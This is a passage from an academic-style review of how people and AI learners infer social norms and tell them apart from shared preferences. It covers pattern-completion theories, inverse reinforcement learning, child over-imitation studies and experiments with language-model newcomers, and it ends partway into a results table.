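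Leibo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rationality. They argue that weighing options by their expected value is an explicit norm that certain communities enforce. Journals reject economists' papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. If the workspace contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits, a network trained on business texts will continue with actions that businesses take to raise profits. It can do this without any reward of its own, because the goal is part of the text it continues.

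The 2026 paper mainly develops this argument. The 2024 paper is over a hundred pages long and also covers AI governance, whereas *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers* lists the newer one among those on human behaviour. The 2026 paper also reinterprets the division between fast and slow thinking. On this view, a single network produces both, and slow thinking is a longer chain of completions. The chain can lead away from the truth, for example when someone good at mathematics uses that skill to explain away figures that contradict their politics.

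If the theory is right, preferences don't explain norms, though norms can still be described as preferences. The 2024 paper defines a person as preferring one option to another in a given context if the network is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. By that definition, anyone who walks round a lawn because of a norm prefers to walk round it. The preference is real, but it summarises what the network does rather than causing it.

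A person's choices may also not all follow a single ranking. Leibo and colleagues describe someone who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club. The first group's sanctions don't distinguish between brands of scotch, while the club encourages smoky ones. Leibo and colleagues see no way to put the two groups' standards on a common scale without knowing the context, and suggest that people follow one group in some settings and the other elsewhere. Reward-based models would need such a scale because they add up penalties.

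### The evidence

The 2026 paper reports no experiments of its own and draws on other researchers' findings, including some about the brain. Language models can predict most of the explainable variation in activity in the brain's language network while people listen or read, and models that are better at predicting the next word also predict this activity better. This is good evidence that prediction matters in understanding language, but much weaker evidence that people use prediction in the same way to choose whether to cross a lawn.

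The findings on behaviour are more relevant. In one experiment, people stopped rationalising their moral judgements while doing a second mental task but made the same judgements, which suggests that their reasons weren't producing the judgements. Expert bow makers among the Hadza in Tanzania didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Leibo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bow makers ask what a master does rather than calculate which design is best. But copying the elders would also be sensible for someone who wanted the best bow and couldn't easily test the alternatives.

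The clearest support for the idea that norms shape preferences comes from same-sex marriage in the United States. States legalised it at different times, so researchers could compare attitudes before and after, and they found evidence that legalisation changed the attitudes themselves. This is hard to reconcile with fixed preferences, but it is consistent with a reward function that changes.

Some evidence counts against this theory. The 2024 paper cites brain-imaging studies in which punishing unfair behaviour activated regions associated with reward, and in which social approval had effects similar to those of other rewards. Leibo and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't immediately suggest a role for dopamine, whereas reward-based theories explain its role well. They reply that their theory offers other useful interpretations, such as distinguishing failures of knowledge from failures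 of reasoning.

### Breaking a norm on purpose

People who do what someone like them would do can still knowingly break a norm, because more than one pattern of behavior may be available to them. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a road where the legal limit is 65 miles per hour and everyone drives at 75. A driver might keep to the limit one day as a law-abiding citizen and drive at 75 the next as someone in a hurry. The network determines which pattern prevails. Loyalty to friends or family can also lead people to do what strangers would consider inappropriate.

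This explains knowing deviation, but the driver at 75 is still following a norm, if only an unofficial one. A shoplifter in a town where nobody steals is harder to explain. The theft could come from another role that the shoplifter has learned, perhaps from films, or from a memory of being short of money. Researchers can nearly always find some such pattern afterwards, which makes the explanation hard to test. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's violation cost leads to a firmer prediction, that the agent should break a prohibition once the reward exceeds a certain amount. Leibo and colleagues' model could produce equally firm predictions if researchers fixed the network, the memories and the questions in advance.

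People also comply with norms they reject. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, note that a society can function while many members only behave as if they agreed with its rules, because of coercion or self-interest. The theory can represent the threat of punishment as text in the workspace. But once compliance depends on how likely and how severe the punishment is, the account looks much like a calculation of expected losses.

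### Could a reward model fit the same facts?

Leibo and colleagues agreed in 2024 that both approaches are general enough to account for all the facts, and that their own concepts could be reduced to rewards. They also don't deny that incentives affect behaviour. They argue that a theory with one mechanism is simpler than one that needs both a drive to maximise and a reward function for every situation. They compare reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to make his astronomy work.

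They support the first half of this claim with a general construction. If a sufficiently powerful network is given a text that describes a game, the goal of maximising some quantity and the current state, and is then asked what the player does, it will name the best move. Pattern completion can therefore imitate any maximiser. But the construction also shows that the theory rules out little, because if it can reproduce whatever a reward model predicts, no success of a reward model can count against it.

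The theory's claim to simplicity is also doubtful. A pattern-completion network contains a vast amount of information from human writing, including what people like and how they pursue it. The modeller still has to choose the memories and the questions. In the fruit example, the modeller told the network that Alice likes apples, which has the same effect as giving apples a high reward. The theory has an advantage only when a simulation includes the experiences that produced the liking, as in the story about rock music.

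Changing tastes are the most promising place to look for a difference. Leibo and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward function, so it fails when someone switches from rock to electronic music. This is a fair objection to the simplest version, but reward modellers can let the reward depend on context, as Guo and colleagues do, or let it change slowly over time. The 2024 paper acknowledges this last option but criticizes the added complexity.

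Inconsistent choices raise the same issue. The 2024 paper gives the example of someone who prefers a beach holiday to mountain climbing, mountain climbing to a cultural trip, and a cultural trip to the beach, because each comparison brings out a different side of their identity. Giving each holiday a fixed number can't produce this cycle, but using numbers that depend on which two holidays are on offer can.

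In this theory, people also learn preferences from what others say, and people usually mention only their first choice. If half of a person's groups rank three options 1, 2, 3 and the other half rank them 3, 2, 1, that person will hear about options 1 and 3 but never about option 2, the compromise, and may learn to take one extreme or the other. Researchers could test this by letting some participants hear full rankings. Leibo and colleagues note, however, that many other mechanisms could also produce polarisation.

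One critic on LessWrong held that "values are free parameters in rational behavior". Leibo rejects this, arguing that conventions, norms and institutions cause personal values. In reply to another objection there, Leibo admitted that it isn't clear how the theory could model the effect of fetal alcohol syndrome on people's control of their emotions, but added that the rational-actor theory has trouble with it too. Leibo thinks all theories are wrong in some ways and should be judged only by whether they are useful. By that test, the choice between the two theories depends on the task. A robot designer who needs to know how heavily people weigh a norm against a delay may still find a numerical estimate more useful than a pattern-completion account.

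### An enforced norm or a habit

The theory's definitions clearly separate norms from habits, because only a norm is backed by a convention of sanctioning, but its mechanism separates them less well. A person becomes more likely to do something after seeing many people do it, and also after seeing people frown at those who don't. After consolidation, both influences are stored in the same weights, and the person may be unable to say which one is influencing their behavior. Deleting the memories of the frowns would no longer reveal the difference.

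The difference between a norm and a habit could still show in how the person responds to others. If someone has learned that colleagues walk round the lawn, their network will predict walking round whether or not there is a norm. Its predictions should differ when the text in the workspace describes a visitor who has just walked across the grass. The network should predict a remark or a disapproving look if there is a norm, and that nobody minds if there is only a habit. To get this right, the person needs to have seen or heard of someone crossing. Otherwise the network must rely on what it has learned about lawns in general, which may be wrong about this one.

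## Can behaviour alone tell a norm from a shared preference?

If everyone avoids an act, a shared dislike of it and a norm against it can predict the same behaviour. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, for example, an agent's choices depend only on its total reward after violation costs. Suppose stepping on a lawn lowers a walker's total reward by 12. The walker may dislike stepping on grass by that amount and believe there is no norm against it, may not mind grass and expect a violation cost of 12, or may have a dislike of 5 and expect a violation cost of 7. Each combination leads to the same choice every day, including days when the walker is late enough to cross the lawn.

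### The lawn in numbers

Suppose a newcomer considers a norm and a shared preference equally likely, and that under either explanation each person has a 95% chance of walking round and a 5% chance of crossing. Each person who walks round multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and each person who crosses multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. The newcomer therefore still gives the norm a probability of 50%, however many people they observe.

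A learner can still become confident that there is a norm if it assumes that a shared dislike would make people only 90% likely to walk round, rather than 95%. Seeing fifty people in a row walk round then raises the probability of a norm to 94%. But nothing in the records supports 90% over 95%, so this confidence comes entirely from a guess about how much people dislike wet grass.

Now suppose a stranger crosses and someone rebukes them. Say the probability of a rebuke is 0.6 if there is a norm and 0.02 if people only share a dislike, since someone who hates wet shoes has little reason to object when another person's shoes get wet. The rebuke multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, so its probability rises from 50% to about 97%. Silence would have been weaker evidence against a norm, multiplying the odds by 0.4 / 0.98 and lowering the probability from 50% to 29%.

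The newcomer may have to wait for this evidence. If one person in twenty crosses and 60% of crossings lead to a rebuke, there is one rebuke for about every 33 people who pass. The result also depends heavily on the 0.02 figure, which is based on the assumption that people who dislike an act don't mind when others do it.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Economists and machine-learning researchers both infer what people want from what they do. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard economic model for doing this is equivalent to the common form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The economic model attributes inconsistent choices to passing tastes that only the chooser can observe, whereas the IRL model assumes that people value some randomness for its own sake. The models describe the mind differently, but with matching settings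 any given action has the same probability under both, so behaviour alone cannot show which is correct.

Even if researchers agree on how people choose, many reward functions fit the same choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that behaviour reveals only how much better one action is than another in the same state. Given one reward function *r* that fits, anyone can construct others:

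*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

Here *h* assigns an arbitrary number to each state, E[*h*(*s*′)] is its expected value in the next state, and γ is the discount factor. In effect, the walker gets a bonus for entering each place and loses it on leaving. The bonuses and losses cancel out, so the best route stays the same, as long as each action still leads where it used to. If someone opens a new gate, two reward functions that fitted the old records equally well can predict different routes.

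*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. The paper also points out that the ambiguity is often harmless, because a learner may only need a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. A newcomer who just wants to get from the car park to the office can copy everyone else without knowing why they walk round the grass. The reason matters when the grass is dry, or when a visitor crosses it and the newcomer has to decide whether to object.

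Rawat and Rust describe two ways to narrow down the reward function. Researchers can assume the reward of one action in each state and measure the others against it. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the records perfectly but may predict badly when circumstances change. Alternatively, researchers can observe people in two environments that work differently enough.

The lawn on a dry day is a second environment. Suppose people who dislike wet grass have only a 10% chance of walking round when the grass is dry, while people following a norm still have a 95% chance. Seeing one person walk round on a dry day then raises the probability of a norm from 50% to about 90%. But this is evidence only against a dislike of *wet* grass. People who dislike walking on any grass, perhaps because it is uneven, would also walk round.

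### When the learner doesn't know how people choose

These remedies assume that researchers know how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner observes only the behaviour, *p*(R), and has to infer both R and *p*.

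Any reward function can then explain any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn one into the other. People who walk round a lawn might:

- want to walk round, and do what they want
- want to cross, and always do the opposite of what they want
- want nothing, and walk round regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't dismiss the odder explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. All three explanations above are close to the minimum length, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so a learner that relies on simplicity can't even distinguish what people want from its opposite. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has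 to specify people's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last point with informal arguments, not a proof.

Their result holds even if the learner can predict perfectly what the person will do in every state. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, not social norms. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

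Norms make the problem harder by adding a third unknown to desires and planning habits. Walking round the lawn could reflect any of the three, and the learner observes only their combined effect.

How much an observer can infer from behaviour depends on what it assumes about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that this person's choices become nearly as good as the best ones on average, it can generally identify only the favourite action in each state. If it assumes the standard choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, it can estimate the whole reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes testing such assumptions by studying how people behave in tasks where researchers already know the reward. For norms, this would mean finding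 situations where researchers know both what people want and which rules they accept.

### Finding norms where there are none

In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues compared inverse reinforcement learning with "norm inference", their term for finding explicit rules that explain behaviour. They considered demonstrators that followed a norm and others that maximised a reward.

The norm-following demonstrator was a simulated care robot that was supposed to help a patient only with the patient's consent. At each step the patient had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, and the robot had to act on the most recent signal. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program learned from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In all 500 trials, the learned policy was wrong on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted.

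Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the IRL program's failure to the lack of memory in ordinary reward functions, because the last signal may have come many steps earlier. Their description of the task casts doubt on this explanation, because the state includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step. After the first signal, a robot could follow the norm perfectly by repeating its last action until a new signal arrived, and a reward for each combination of state and action could teach it this. The IRL program instead gave one reward value to each of the six states. Since the patient's signals didn't depend on what the robot did, such values could favour only constant care or no care. Their other example, the machine that must not turn back at the middle state, is better evidence that some norms need memory.

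The researchers didn't run norm inference on the care task. They had written the correct rule in temporal logic to control the demonstrator, so their method could find it in principle, but they expected the search to take a long time.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested norm inference on the reward-driven demonstrators. In each of 50 trials, an agent moved around a grid of sixteen squares with randomly chosen rewards. The program inferred rules that explained the agent's movements, and a second agent then followed those rules. In many cases the second agent earned almost as much as the first. The researchers consider this encouraging because it suggests that norm inference can reproduce behaviour that no norm produced. But it is a problem for anyone trying to distinguish norms from preferences, because the program attributed rules to demonstrators that had no norms. An IRL program can only return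 rewards and a norm-inference program can only return rules, so a good fit from either doesn't show which of them the demonstrator had.

Kasenberg and colleagues compare their method to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Dennett held that one can predict an object's behaviour from its physics, from the purpose of its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. The last approach, the intentional stance, can work even if the object has neither. For example, one can predict a chess program's moves well by assuming that it wants to win. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that attributing a norm to an agent can be useful in the same way.

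This is a reasonable defence of norm inference as a way to predict what a demonstrator will do. It is less helpful in the lawn example, where people would walk round the grass whether they were following a norm or disliked walking on it, and the newcomer needs to know what happens to someone who walks across.

### Acting against self-interest

Given prior information about agents' goals, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner and Scobee and Sastry's method both treat a sacrifice as evidence of a norm or constraint. But a preference-based model can explain any sacrifice by adding a reward for making it. For example, if someone leaves a ripe apple on a neighbour's land, the model can assign them a preference for leaving it there.

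Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that people take it. This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly, so nobody would ever seem to act against their own interests. To avoid such empty explanations, researchers have to fix some rewards in advance. This is sometimes easy to justify, as in a study Rawat and Rust describe of people reading serial fiction, where researchers set the reward for quitting the story at zero. It is harder to find a natural baseline for how much someone minds walking on grass.

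### Who objects, and why

Sanctions provide the evidence of a norm in Hadfield and Weingast's account and in Vinitsky and colleagues' model. But an observer first has to recognise a sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that all their agents know which events count as sanctions, although they note that drivers honk to warn as well as to scold.

The observer also has to guess why someone punished. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) had participants read about invented societies where an authority caught someone doing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and responded with harsh punishment, mild punishment or none. The 358 participants in the first study generally thought the act was more wrong if the authority had punished it. This effect was only about half as large when the authority didn't particularly care about justice as when it did. In a second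 study, participants tended to learn more from punishment by the offender's ally than by a competitor. Radkani and colleagues explain these results with a Bayesian model in which people infer the wrongness of the act and the punisher's motives together.

A rebuke from the caretaker who has to reseed the lawn is therefore weaker evidence of a norm than one from a passer-by. If the caretaker has a 60% chance of objecting when there is a norm and a 30% chance when there isn't, the rebuke doubles the odds of a norm, raising its probability from 50% to only 67%.

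The more serious difficulty is that people can have preferences about what others do. If everyone hates to see footprints on a lawn, the chance of a rebuke might be 0.6 even without a norm, and seeing one would leave the probability of a norm at 50%. The taste for enforcement that Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents is also a preference about others' conduct, but unlike a hatred of footprints, it doesn't concern any particular act.

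People also enforce rules that work against their material interests, as Abbink and colleagues found in the game with wasteful contributions. Players could not easily retaliate, because identifiers changed each round and the game did not reveal who had punished whom. When asked why they had punished others, players mostly mentioned fairness or raising contributions, not personal benefit or spite. This makes material self-interest an unlikely explanation, but a preference for equal contributions would still fit these results.

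People's responses to the threat of punishment are less informative. According to *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment*, people who want to follow a norm avoid punishment because it signals disapproval, while purely self-interested people avoid it for their own reasons. In both cases, stronger punishment should increase compliance.

### Differences between roles

A norm can require something of one role and not another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner allows for this by including separate duties for cleaners and farmers. If only cleaners clean, a shared preference can't explain the difference.

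Preferences can also differ by role, because people who don't mind dirty work may be more likely to become cleaners. A reward function can include the role as context, much as Guo and colleagues' model includes a guest's wish for a drink. Watching the same person change roles would be better evidence. If a caretaker crosses the lawn freely at work but walks round it on a day off, a personal taste for walking on grass doesn't explain the difference well. The simulations contain no such evidence because agents never change roles.

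Even a change in behaviour when someone changes role isn't conclusive evidence of a norm. A caretaker may wear boots at work and good shoes on days off, so an observer would need to know whether anything relevant changed besides what people expect.

### Differences between groups

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that norms vary greatly between cultures. Tastes do too, so a difference in behaviour between two groups isn't enough to identify a norm. The variation between Vinitsky and colleagues' simulated groups is more informative, because groups with the same mix of tastes settled on different colours of berry. Researchers can rarely be as sure that two real communities have the same tastes.

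*When the Norm is Wrong* (2026) tries to separate norms from preferences statistically, using data on who takes up microfinance loans. It divides the benefit of taking up a loan into a household's own taste, which depends on characteristics such as income and social standing, and a social-norm term based on what connected households are likely to do. The model estimates the social-norm term by comparing households whose connections behave differently. To do so, it assumes that the characteristics of connected households matter only through those households' own decisions.

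If that assumption is wrong, the model could attribute other influences to the norm, such as richer neighbours telling people about good business opportunities that make a loan more attractive. The norm term also measures what others do (prevalence, in Malle and colleagues' terms), not whether they demand it, so a preference for doing what one's neighbours do would fit just as well.

Experimenters can partly solve this problem by inventing the norms. Wynn and colleagues invented 48 for their tests of language models, such as a requirement to write more than 400 words. Because these norms are arbitrary and unlikely to appear in the training data, a model that comes to follow them has probably learned them from the community. This largely rules out existing preferences and prior knowledge as explanations, but not a general tendency to imitate others.

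### What people say

Asking people seems the simplest way to tell a norm from a shared preference. Sarathy and colleagues' survey and Olson and Forbus's language-based system both rely on what people say is permitted. Someone who says "I wouldn't mind, but you're not allowed" distinguishes the norm from their own preference.

Statements about what people prefer are less helpful. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses choices between pairs of options and proves that they can't separate how much people value each option from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default. In its model, the log-odds of choosing option *i* over option *j* are

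β(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ) + η

where *v* is the value of each option, β is the amount of attention and η is the default tendency. Suppose people choose "walk round" over "cross" 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1. With β = 1, they may value walking round by 1 more than crossing and have no default. They may equally value crossing by 1 more and have a default of 2 in favour of walking round. More answers of the same kind can't settle the matter. If the default comes from a norm, a learner that takes the answers at face value will mistake the norm for a preference.

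Asking people directly about norms avoids this particular problem, but they may not know the answer. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes what a person considers appropriate from what they believe others consider appropriate, and notes that people may be unable to observe others' views directly. They may therefore guess from their own. A survey that asks both questions can at least find cases where the answers differ. If most people say they don't mind crossing but think others do, a shared dislike is a poor explanation for why they walk round.

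A preference-based model can still treat speech as another action that people choose for its rewards. For example, someone who wants to protect a lawn might invent a rule against walking on it. This possibility is a good reason to doubt a single speaker with a stake in the rule, but a weak reason to doubt many people with different interests who independently describe the same rule.

### What data can settle

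Data can count against any particular preference that predicts different behaviour from a norm, but they can't rule out every preference. A modeller can always add a preference for avoiding whatever the community forbids and objecting to whatever it condemns, which would match the norm in every situation. That preference would change as soon as the community's standard changed, so it is much closer to Bicchieri's conditional preference than to a dislike of grass.

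Researchers can therefore test for the difference between a dislike that doesn't depend on other people's expectations and a motive that does. They would need to change those expectations while keeping everything else the same, for instance by convincing some walkers that nobody minds if they cross. If those walkers start crossing and the others don't, a fixed dislike can't be the whole explanation. But if a preference depends on the community's expectations in the same way a norm does, whether to call it a norm or a preference is a matter of definition that no further observation can settle.

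Most of the models don't use data of this kind to separate norms from preferences. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, like Scobee and Sastry, separate the two by specifying the agents' desires in advance. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn from data which acts the group punishes, but the researchers tell them which events are punishments. The researchers can see from evidence such as the fields of blue berries that the group's norm differs from its members' tastes, because they chose those tastes themselves. An agent in that world sees only who zaps whom, and would have to work out the others' tastes before it could draw the same conclusion.

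## Does a learner need a prior notion of a norm?

Suppose a newcomer sees someone cross the lawn and then sees a colleague rebuke them. To learn a norm from this, the newcomer has to take the rebuke as a response to a violation. Someone with no idea that communities permit some acts and forbid others might only conclude that the colleague is bad-tempered. One view is therefore that learners must expect norms to exist before they can find any. The opposing view is that general learning is enough. A newcomer can notice what people do and how others react, avoid acts that get a bad reaction, and form the idea of a norm later or not at all.

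Bayes' rule gives some support to the view that learners need a prior notion of a norm, because a hypothesis with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the learner sees. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, for example, assumes that everyone shares one set of norms drawn from 68 candidates, so it can't learn any others. But a learner could also build new hypotheses from simpler ones. It could combine "people here rarely do this" with "anyone who does gets a dirty look", which together contain most of what a newcomer needs to know without mentioning norms.

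Other models start with less prior knowledge of norms. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start without information about which acts are wrong, but the program labels which events are sanctions. The pattern-completion theory has no separate component for norms, though its network learns from human writing, which is full of norms.

### Children who copy too much

Psychologists have looked for an early notion of norms in over-imitation, the copying of behaviour that neither the task nor any norm requires. Researchers first saw it in three- and four-year-olds who watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box and then copied even the steps that visibly did nothing. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps.

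Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a version of the experiment that is more relevant to norms. After the demonstration and the child's own turn, a puppet takes a turn and leaves out the useless step. Children often criticise the puppet for making a mistake, without being asked. They seem to take the demonstration to show how everyone should do the task, and not only how to get the reward.

Children might also criticise the puppet because they wrongly believe that the useless step helps to release the reward. In 2010, Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson argued that norm learning explains over-imitation better than such mistakes do. Kenward later tested the idea with a puppet and children aged three and five. Most of the children protested when the puppet left out the unnecessary step, even after it had reached the goal. A mistaken belief about causes doesn't explain this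 well, because the puppet had just shown that the step wasn't needed. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also found results that were hard to reconcile with causal confusion, or with the idea that children copy adults to bond with them.

In a 2016 study, Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied useless actions less when copying had a material cost. We would expect this if children weigh a supposed rule against other considerations. But a learner driven only by rewards would also do this, so selective copying alone doesn't show that children have a notion of a norm.

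Some over-imitation seems more automatic. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of it among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. The paper considers a strategy of copying everything first and dropping whatever later proves useless, which requires no idea of a norm. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied helpful and antisocial people equally at first, and preferred to copy the helpful ones only once they knew several ways to do the task. The criticism of the puppet is therefore better evidence of an early notion of norms than the copying.

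### The case for general learning

In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an influential model in which people are born with a psychology specialised for norms. One mechanism detects signs of a norm in other people's behaviour and works out what the norm requires. Another stores the norm, motivates the person to comply with it, and produces the urge to punish violators. In this model, children learn the content of norms from their community, but genetic evolution supplied the mechanisms. Sripada and Stich pointed out that norms exist in every society and matter greatly to people's lives, that children follow and enforce them from an early age, and that people comply even when nobody could catch them.

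The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that none of this requires inborn mechanisms for norms. Reading, for example, is important in many societies but too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early development would be evidence of an inborn mechanism only if children had too little opportunity to learn, but adults give them plenty of information through praise, emotional reactions and casual remarks.

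In Heyes's alternative, young children comply with norms and enforce them using processes they share with many animals. A child learns that giving someone a toy brings a hug the same way it learns that reaching for a toy brings the toy. With repetition, giving can become pleasant in itself, so the child continues without the hug. Later, mainly through conversation, children develop explicit ideas of what others expect and what is allowed or forbidden. Heyes calls this a "cognitive gadget", a specialised way of thinking that people acquire from their culture instead of their genes.

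One piece of evidence for this account is that people confuse what is common with what is right. Researchers told children aged four to thirteen that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, with explanations such as "that's not allowed". A mechanism that evolved to detect requirements shouldn't produce this confusion so easily. Evidence also suggests that culture shapes explicit thinking about norms. Scores on tests of moral reasoning rise with years of formal education, and teenagers' moral development is related to the quality of their conversations with parents and friends. These are correlations, so they show less about causes than an experiment would.

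Heyes also explains the puppet experiments without assuming that children have a notion of a norm. In this account, the children have just watched the adult's method, so the puppet's different method is an unpleasant surprise. They have also learned that words such as "no", "stop" and "must" tend to change what others do. Heyes adds that seeing one adult do something once is poor evidence that a community requires it. But this point could also support the opposing view, because children who draw such a strong conclusion from one demonstration may already expect demonstrations to show how things are done.

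If unfamiliarity causes the protests, children should protest less when both methods are equally familiar. They should even object to the adult's method if experimenters first reward them for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If the children are instead applying an explicit rule, neither change should make much difference. Heyes offers the account as a framework for such tests and doesn't claim to have shown that it is right.

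Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, doubt that the account explains what makes behaviour normative. If complying and enforcing are enough, many simple animals might count as following norms. Conformity is widespread, and occurs even in fruit flies. Females that watch another female mate later prefer males like the one she chose, and these preferences can spread into local traditions. If norms also require language about what is appropriate, animals can't have them by definition, but researchers should investigate whether they do.

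Monsó and Moore also argue that Heyes needs to explain how people came to make normative claims without assuming that they already understood normative concepts. "I do not like your behavior" reports a dislike, whereas "Your behavior is inappropriate" appeals to something beyond the speaker. Heyes can explain how a child acquires normative concepts today, since the child grows up among people who already use them, but says much less about how the first people acquired them. That gap is serious for a theory of human evolution, but it matters less for a newcomer, who joins a community that already talks about what is allowed.

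Language models are trained on a great deal of text about norms, so we can't use them to test whether a learner could manage without it. We can still use them to test whether general knowledge of norms is enough to learn a new one.

### Newcomers to a debating group

Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, into a debating group with two agents that knew a hidden norm. The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a star symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs, or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". The group discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the other agents shared their answers and reasoning. Otherwise they replied only "No response." The newcomer watched the others during the first debate and took part increasingly often after that.

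Following the norm was worthwhile, because the newcomer answered more questions correctly with the others' help. Yet a newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

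- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in the other agents' conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the norm and then edits the message to fit it.
- Contrastive also compares the other agents' conversations with messages that got the newcomer excluded.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe about the norm and uses it to revise the description.

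The modules made newcomers much more likely to follow the norms, though results varied widely. Wynn and colleagues conclude that learners need some kind of normative architecture. However, the most successful module, Direct Edit, had an average of 61%, and its instructions don't mention norms, rules or sanctions. The instructions for Infer + Edit ask for the group's "normative criteria", but newcomers using it followed the norm only 12% of the time on GPT-5 nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B, compared with 63% on the larger Gemma 4 31B.

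The memory-only newcomer may therefore have lacked only an instruction to write like the others. It had been instructed to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. A model could easily take that as a reason to be more polite or persuasive, instead of checking whether everyone else's messages contained a star.

Many failures also had little to do with the idea of a norm. Newcomers with modules followed norms about inserting a symbol or phrase 61% of the time on average, but norms about using something an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Language models can learn such a rule and still miscount. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm about starting with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but an equivalent norm about "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. Having or lacking a general notion of norms can't explain that difference.

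### Copying habits that nobody enforced

To see whether newcomers could distinguish norms from habits, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that the others didn't enforce. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member also wrote in lower case and another used many exclamation marks. The newcomers copied the habits too, and those that followed the norm better generally copied more. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

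Copying everything can be a sensible precaution when it takes little effort, as adding an extra star does. If a newcomer has noticed four unusual features and has no idea which one the group requires, including all four guarantees a reply, whereas leaving out one at random carries a 25% risk of exclusion.

The researchers therefore made copying a disadvantage. They limited messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least twelve steps of reasoning. A newcomer that understood what the group enforced should have dropped the sonnet and kept the smiley face. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with almost every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for running the modules, both fell by more than half. Both fell especially far for the combinations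 that had copied most before, which suggests that the newcomers kept copying.

Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who copy less when copying is costly. But the children have an easier problem, because they can see through the wall of the box that a step does nothing, and they still get the reward if they skip it. A debating newcomer that leaves out the wrong feature gets only silence, and can't tell from that what was missing. Adults also copied useless actions at high rates in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, so the difference between people and models may be smaller than the comparison with preschoolers suggests.

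The design of the modules also explains part of the failure. Direct Edit and Infer + Edit learn only from examples of members who follow the norm, so their data contains none of the refusals that would distinguish an enforced feature from a habit. They could still use the fact that both members share the norm while only one has each habit, but that is a weaker clue. Contrastive and Theory of Mind use the group's reactions, and there is some evidence that they copied less. The most direct test would have been to leave out one feature at a time and check whether the group still replied, but none of the modules was designed to do this.

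### Fifty hidden norms in 200 steps

Li and colleagues' NormGym gives newcomers clearer sanctions. The newcomer moves around a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents and has to reach two goals in order, such as the counter and then a door. One of 50 arbitrary norms is in force. Some forbid an area or a door, and others restrict when agents may move, fix the shape of a queue, or assign seats and doors by social group. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears on that agent for one step.

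The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm. At each step, it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then keeps its final belief for three new test episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place. The researchers designed these tests so that taking the shortest route would break the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

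| Newcomer | Success in the café |
|---|---|
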